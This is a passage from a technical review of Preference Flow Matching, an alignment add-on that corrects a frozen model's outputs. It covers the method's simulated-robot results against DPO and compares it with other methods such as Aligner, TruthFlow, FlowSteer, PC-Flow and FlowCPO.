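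The autoencoder limits quality even when the flow works perfectly. Lee trained it on Wikipedia and warns that it may do worse on text that is conversational or otherwise unconventional, as many film reviews are. It accepts at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Encoding and decoding a text can also change its meaning, even without the flow. In one of Lee's examples, a sentence in which the writer gives his name as Linus comes back as a claim that he was named after Linus. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the autoencoder is a limitation and leave long texts to future work.

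Lee also reports that simple vector arithmetic on these lists of numbers can change a text's tone or topic. Adding the average difference between positive and negative reviews to every review might therefore work too, and would take much less compute. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the flow and how much from the way the autoencoder arranges text.

### Simulated robots

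Kim and colleagues' most thorough experiments used recordings of four simulated robots (ant, hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d) from D4RL, a public collection. Each robot had recordings from a random, a medium and an expert controller, for a total of 12 datasets. *D4RL* (2020) defines a normalized score on which 0 is the average result of random actions and 100 is that of an expert.

For each dataset, Kim and colleagues first trained a reference model to imitate the recorded actions, a method called behavior cloning (BC). They then used this model to generate 1,000 pairs of ten-step action sequences, with the two sequences in each pair starting from the same state. A script labeled the sequence with the higher true reward as preferred. In use, the reference model generates a sequence of actions and the flow adjusts it before the robot moves.

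DPO fine-tuned the same BC model. Kim and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100 and reported the best result, which made the comparison fair to DPO. Another baseline was a new model trained from scratch to imitate only the preferred sequences. The table shows averages over the four robots, with five random seeds for each dataset.

| Recordings | BC | DPO | PFM | Imitation of preferred sequences |
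|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.62 | 9.60 | 10.84 | 8.79 |
| Medium | 61.08 | 66.13 | 67.89 | 61.05 |
| Expert | 109.19 | 111.75 | 110.58 | 38.06 |
| All 12 datasets | 59.97 | 62.49 | 63.10 | 35.97 |

PFM scores higher than DPO on random and medium recordings and lower on expert ones. Its overall lead is 0.61 points, which is small compared with the variation between seeds. On the medium walker2d data, for example, the standard deviation is 15.8 for PFM and 12.05 for DPO. If the seeds are treated as independent, the overall difference has a standard error of about 0.9, so the results don't establish which method is better on average. PFM's improvement over BC is more convincing, at 3.1 points with a standard error of about 1.5.

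PFM's lead over DPO also depends on one robot, the hopper. PFM beat DPO by 4.46 points on the random hopper data and by 5.29 on the medium hopper data, but without the three hopper datasets, DPO is ahead by 0.29 on average. These two hopper gains look real, since both are larger than either method's standard deviation. On the random data, though, PFM still scored only 7.7, compared with 3.2 for DPO, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

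PFM scored higher than DPO on seven datasets, lower on four, and the same on one. On five datasets the gap exceeded both methods' standard deviations, and PFM was ahead on four of those. On the fifth, the expert halfcheetah data, PFM scored 90.05, below both DPO (92.15) and the unmodified BC model (91.02). So PFM can match DPO here without changing the model's weights, which is useful to someone who can't change them, but the results don't establish that it is more accurate.

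Kim and colleagues also claim that PFM varies less between seeds. The medium ant data strongly support this, with standard deviations of 2.47 for PFM, 13.93 for DPO and 21.48 for BC. The pattern is weaker across all 12 datasets, with PFM varying less than DPO on seven.

As evidence that reward overfitting causes DPO's failures, they analyze one episode of a DPO-trained ant. Of the four moments they picked out, the ant was stable at the two where DPO's implicit reward was too low or about right, and failing at the two where it was too high. This fits their explanation, but one episode can't show how often overestimation leads to a fall. The fall could also cause the overestimation, because an ant that has begun to topple enters unfamiliar positions where the implicit reward is likely to be wrong. Overfitting also didn't stop DPO from beating PFM on the expert ant data, 134.96 to 132.20.

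### Imitating the preferred sequences

The imitation baseline tests whether the flow is necessary, since a new model trained on the preferred samples could also produce outputs distributed like them and replace the old model. On average, this baseline did much worse than the unmodified BC model, and on the expert halfcheetah data it scored 4.77, against 91.02 for BC.

Most of that failure may come from the amount of data. The baseline was trained on 1,000 sequences of ten steps, or 10,000 steps. According to *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a medium D4RL dataset contains a million data points, so the BC model was trained on about a hundred times as many. PFM keeps that model and has to learn only a correction. The result is good evidence that a small preference dataset is more useful for learning a correction than for training a replacement.

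The experiments don't show that a flow is the best kind of correction, because Kim and colleagues didn't test two obvious alternatives. Fine-tuning the BC model on the preferred sequences would have kept the benefit of the large dataset, and a plain network that predicts a better action sequence in one step would not have needed access to the weights. Even with its disadvantage, imitation had the best score on two datasets, including 99.67 on the medium ant data.

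### Testing the starting point

The last experiment measures how much performance suffers when the flow starts from ordinary outputs of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of rejected ones. Kim and colleagues chose walker2d because PFM struggled most there. To start from the true $p_0$, they sampled two action sequences in each state, used the true reward to find the worse one, and passed it through the flow. They also tested a method they call planning, which samples two sequences and carries out the better one. Both methods need the true reward at inference, so they serve only as comparisons. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

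| Method | Random data | Medium data | Expert data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.47 ± 0.10 | 60.35 ± 18.16 | 108.62 ± 0.39 | 56.81 |
| PFM from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 1.77 ± 0.13 | 72.59 ± 15.80 | 108.38 ± 0.28 | 60.91 |
| PFM from $p_0$ | 2.03 ± 1.01 | 80.58 ± 1.80 | 109.19 ± 0.37 | 63.93 |
| Better of two | 1.93 ± 0.13 | 76.27 ± 7.97 | 109.08 ± 0.21 | 62.43 |

Starting from $p_0$ gave a higher average than starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Most of the 3-point difference comes from the medium data, where results vary too much between seeds to be sure of it. The expert data give a smaller but clearer result, where the 0.81-point difference is about four times its standard error. Starting from the wrong distribution therefore measurably worsens the results, and on expert data it turned a small gain over BC into a small loss. The extra push improved outputs that were already good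 in the one-dimensional example of the previous section, but it can spoil a walking robot's good sequence of movements.

Kim and colleagues attribute PFM's weak results on expert data to this mismatch, arguing that an expert model's output is nearly optimal and so has almost no chance of belonging to $p_0$. That doesn't follow from their definition, under which half of any model's outputs are distributed as $p_0$, however good the model is. A simpler explanation is that there was little left to gain, since even picking the truly better of two expert sequences raised the score by only 0.46.

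The flow from $p_0$ beat the better of two samples, 63.93 to 62.43, and the authors conclude that a flow can align outputs better than "an exhaustive search". But the theory predicts a tie, because the flow's target $p_1$ is the distribution of the better of two samples.

The data are consistent with that tie. The 1.5-point lead has a standard error of about 1.2, and nearly all of it comes from the medium data, where the score for picking the better sequence varied by 8 points between seeds. If the lead is real, it must come from the network being imperfectly trained, perhaps because averaging over many pairs gives smoother movements. The search also compared only two candidates in each state. Picking the best of four or eight would have been a harder test, and it would have been possible with the same true reward used to score the two.

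## How it compares with fine-tuning and other add-on methods

RLHF and DPO change a model once, and generating each output then takes no more compute than before. PFM needs much less training, but it has to correct every output separately.

| | RLHF | DPO | PFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights | Weights and output probabilities | Sampled outputs only |
| Reward assumptions | Usually Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | None for a single round |
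| Control over strength | $\beta$, set before training | $\beta$, set before training | Number of rounds or passes |
| Extra work per output | None | None | Several evaluations of the flow network, plus encoding and decoding for text |
| Text of varying length | No extra step | No extra step | Needs an autoencoder |

The saving in training grows with the size of the model being aligned. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates this saving for a different add-on, a 7-billion-parameter language model that corrects another model's answers. Aligning a 70-billion-parameter model would take 11.25 times the resources needed to train this corrector if done with DPO, and 22.5 times if done with RLHF. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios are only 1.125 and 2.25. These figures assume that the four networks used in RLHF are all the same size. PFM's flow is far smaller than this corrector,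 so its saving in training should be larger, but a busy service would have to do extra computation on every request.

The methods also differ in how finely a user can set the strength of alignment. With RLHF and DPO, $\beta$ can take any positive value, but changing it requires retraining. PFM's strength rises only in whole rounds or, with repeated application, in whole passes. The user can choose the number of passes for each request. Stopping the solver early wouldn't give a finer setting, because halfway through, an exact flow produces points distributed like averages of a rejected and a preferred output. For digits, this could mean two numerals superimposed.

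### The authors' own comparison

Kim and colleagues compare PFM with five other methods on whether each avoids a separate reward model, avoids reward assumptions such as Bradley-Terry, and works on black-box models. Only PFM does all three. IPO, the bounded alternative to DPO, does the first two but does not work on black-box models. Flow-to-Better, a diffusion method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, avoids a separate reward model and works on black-box models, but it relies on reward assumptions.

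These questions favor PFM. They leave out the work per output, control over strength and handling of text, where RLHF and DPO have the advantage. The table also omits two simple black-box methods, prompting and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling requires a way to score outputs on every request, which PFM doesn't, but prompting takes almost no effort to try.

Flow-to-Better is the method in the table most similar to PFM. According to Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn less preferred data into more preferred data, much as PFM's flow does. But they used it mainly to generate extra examples and then trained a new controller to imitate them, whereas PFM keeps the existing controller.

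This difference matters for the black-box column because Flow-to-Better doesn't need the old model's weights, but it replaces that model. Training a replacement is practical for a simulated robot but hardly practical for GPT-4. Where it is practical, the replacement adds no computation per action, which would be an advantage over PFM.

Kim and colleagues didn't include Flow-to-Better in their robot experiments, although it would have been a natural baseline. Their imitation baseline did badly with only 1,000 preferred sequences, and Flow-to-Better can produce more of them.

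### Correcting answers as text

Aligner, which Ji and colleagues presented at the same conference as PFM, also corrects finished outputs from a frozen model, but it works directly in text. A small language model reads the question and the original answer, then writes a corrected answer. Aligner requires neither the larger model's weights nor an autoencoder.

Ji and colleagues trained their corrector on edited versions of the original answers, whereas PFM's $y^+$ is a separate attempt at the same request. They collected answers from several open models to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised these answers according to written principles, leaving an answer unchanged if it already met them. Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy answers, which improved its final performance.

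Ji and colleagues tested correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 11 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, neither of which had supplied original answers for the training data. The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved harmlessness by 23.8% on average. For helpfulness, they report an average gain of 68.9% in their abstract and 21.9% in their main text. The larger figure matches the average over their tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues, while the smaller matches the average helpfulness gain on two sets of safety-related questions. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the test.

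The same corrector made three of the 11 models less helpful on one of the safety sets, with Llama2-70B-Chat losing 6.6%. But the smallest corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 55.0% to 58.3%, so a small model can sometimes improve the answers of a much stronger one.

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a rival method and criticizes Aligner on two points. Aligner can't begin until the original answer is complete, so the user waits longer for the first word. It also trains on rejected answers but in use receives ordinary ones, which may differ from its training data.

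In one of the paper's tests, correctors with 1 or 3 billion parameters were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies from Anthropic's HH dataset. The table gives helpfulness win rates against the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

| Model being corrected | Alone | With Aligner | With the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on preferred replies | 58.6% | 50.5% | 61.1% |
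| Llama 8B, after DPO | 68.0% | 55.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned on preferred replies | 61.5% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 14B, after DPO | 74.5% | 60.1% | 75.4% |

Aligner lowered all four scores, and the two DPO-trained models' scores fell the most. That fits the second criticism, because the better a model's answers are, the less they resemble the rejected replies in the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the corrector writes the final answer, and a model with 1 billion parameters may write worse than one with 8 billion.

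The test isn't a fair replication of Ji and colleagues' results, since it used smaller correctors and was run by the developers of a competing method. But it may be more relevant to PFM than the original results, because the HH replies, like PFM's pairs, aren't edited copies of each other.

Both criticisms also apply to PFM. Its encoder needs the complete text before the flow can start, which would rule out showing an answer word by word as the large model produces it. This matters less for images and short action sequences, which are of little use until complete. The problem of unfamiliar inputs is the same mismatch between $p_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that lowered PFM's scores on the walking robot. The limit on writing ability applies too, because the autoencoder's decoder produces the final text, however capable the original model was.

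One possible remedy for the mismatch, which Kim and colleagues didn't test, is to include unchanged examples in the training data, as Aligner does. Half of PFM's training pairs could still run from $y^-$ to $y^+$, and the other half could run from $y^+$ to itself, with a target velocity of zero. The starting points would then follow $\tfrac12 p_0 + \tfrac12 p_1$, which is exactly $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the end points would still follow $p_1$. An ideal flow trained this way would carry the reference model's ordinary outputs to the intended distribution without overshooting, and the change would need no new labels.

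The rival method avoids the delay by working on one token, or word fragment, at a time. The frozen model proposes several candidates for the next token, a small language model reweights them, and one is then drawn at random according to the new weights. But the two models must share a vocabulary, and the user must be able to intervene at every token. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* acknowledges that closed commercial models are a problem for this approach.

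### Flows inside a language model

Applying the flow inside the language model also avoids both the delay and the autoencoder. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. The list has the same length for every token, so a flow can act on it directly. Changing activations during generation is called steering, and the simplest version adds one fixed vector to all of them. Three groups have used flows to make the change depend on the input. Their methods leave the model's weights unchanged but need to read and overwrite its activations, which a customer with black-box access can't do.

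Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, tried to make answers more truthful. For each training question, they subtracted the average activations of a wrong answer from those of a correct one to get a correction vector. Their flow starts from the question's activations and ends at this vector. TruthFlow then keeps only the part of the vector that lies in a few directions common to the training corrections, and adds it to the activations of every token. The flow therefore generates a correction rather than moving a bad state to a good one itself.

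Wang and colleagues trained TruthFlow on half of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the other half, it raised the share of truthful answers by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six models. On three other sets of questions, the gain was less than one point. For Llama 3, the flow alone raised truthfulness only from 52.3% to 53.6%, and restricting the correction to the common directions brought it to 64.8%.

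FlowSteer is closer to PFM because its flow runs from an undesired distribution to a desired one. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, used it to shorten the working that reasoning models write before they answer. They trained a flow from activations associated with long-winded reasoning to those associated with concise reasoning, and applied it at each paragraph break. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five mathematics and coding tests rose from 68.5% to 74.5%, and the number of tokens fell by 22%. Steering with a fixed vector gave most of this benefit, with 73.1% accuracy and 14% fewer tokens.

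Li and colleagues found that a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, a problem that anyone using PFM on activations might also meet. With a squared-error loss like PFM's, these values dominate training, and the network fits everything else poorly. When the trained network is used, its errors can push a point further and further off course, toward infinity. Li and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each coordinate with its median and interquartile range, which extreme values barely affect, and by using a loss that grows only linearly for large errors. On one mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.6% with both changes and under 2% if either was missing.

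The other problem is that some points hardly move. The long-winded and concise activations lie close together, so many training pairs are short and train the network to predict a velocity near zero. Li and colleagues made this worse by matching each starting point with a nearby end point, a technique that otherwise simplifies training. Their solution adds a push toward regions that are more typical of concise reasoning than of long-winded reasoning. With it, the small model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 13.3% to 33.3%, though that test has only 30 problems and the result comes from a single run. The theoretical drawback is that the altered field no longer carries one distribution exactly to the other. An exact flow may leave some points almost in place where the two distributions overlap, so small movements aren't necessarily errors.

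Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained one network to steer a language model toward any concept that a user describes in words. Their method, flow-based activation steering, moves the model's activations along a learned velocity field. Training adjusts the field so that the model becomes more likely to produce example texts that show the concept. It doesn't use flow matching or rejected examples.

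Jin and colleagues evaluated the method on AxBench, which scores steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads. On concepts absent from training, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 1.015 with the flow and 0.762 when a prompt asked for the concept. For a 9-billion-parameter model the lead was much smaller, 1.113 to 1.091. They describe their method as the first trained steering method to beat prompting consistently on this benchmark, so PFM may not beat prompting either. Kim and colleagues never compared the two, although prompting needs only black-box access. Prompting would probably work better on a current commercial model than on GPT-2, which follows instructions poorly.

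The PFM experiments left open whether a flow does better than a network that makes the whole correction in one step. In another test by Jin and colleagues, cutting their method from three steps to one lowered its score from 1.015 to 0.837, while using more than three brought no significant gain. This is evidence that several steps work better than one, although their method uses different training from PFM and operates in a different kind of space.

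### Image generators

Many current image generators are themselves flow models that turn random noise into a picture. As a result, some methods have names and vocabulary similar to PFM's but work differently.

*PC-Flow* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generator frozen and trains a small classifier to score partly formed images, using pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other. At each step of generation, PC-Flow computes a small change to the image that would raise the classifier's score and adds a multiple of that change to the generator's velocity. Changing the multiple adjusts the strength of this guidance continuously, without retraining. In a user study of five generators, people chose PC-Flow's picture 26.4% of the time and the unmodified base model's 12.3%.

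Wang and colleagues say that PC-Flow achieves "DPO-level alignment". Their tables don't test this claim, because they compare PC-Flow only with the base model and three other generators, none of which is a DPO-trained version of the base model. PC-Flow needs access to every step of the generation process. This is less access than DPO needs, but a service that returns only finished pictures wouldn't provide it. PFM could work with such a service.

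*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) changes the generator's weights, so it is a form of fine-tuning, not an add-on. Its two target distributions have the same form as PFM's $p_1$ and $p_0$, except that the probability that an output is good replaces the win probability. FlowCPO combines the velocities of the generator being trained and a slowly updated copy of it in two mirrored ways, rather than learning a path from one distribution to the other. One combination is trained to turn noise into preferred images, and the other to turn noise into rejected ones. Training both together moves the generator toward the preferred images and away from the rejected ones.

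Han and colleagues compared FlowCPO with FlowDPO, a version of DPO for flow models. When the preference pairs came from the model they were training, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, and FlowDPO scored 0.81. On rendering text, FlowCPO scored 0.87 and FlowDPO scored 0.74. With pairs from elsewhere, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but fine-tuning on only the preferred images did better on several measures of general appeal.

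### Independent uptake

A search for PFM by name on the preprint server arXiv returned only the original paper and the October 2026 survey by Nahim and colleagues. The search could have missed a replication, or a study that used PFM as a baseline without mentioning it prominently. The survey explains PFM's loss and suggests that flow-based alignment may make training more stable, but it provides no new measurements of the method.

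Later work on similar problems seems to have developed separately from PFM. The papers that introduced FlowSteer, flow-based activation steering and PC-Flow don't cite Kim and colleagues, and neither does the February 2025 version of the TruthFlow paper. The 2025 criticism of Aligner doesn't cite them either, although it is about separating alignment from the model. Han and colleagues leave PFM out of their table of flow-based alignment methods. Citations do connect FlowSteer and flow-based activation steering to each other and to TruthFlow, since Li and colleagues cite TruthFlow, and Jin and colleagues cite both TruthFlow and Li and colleagues' paper.
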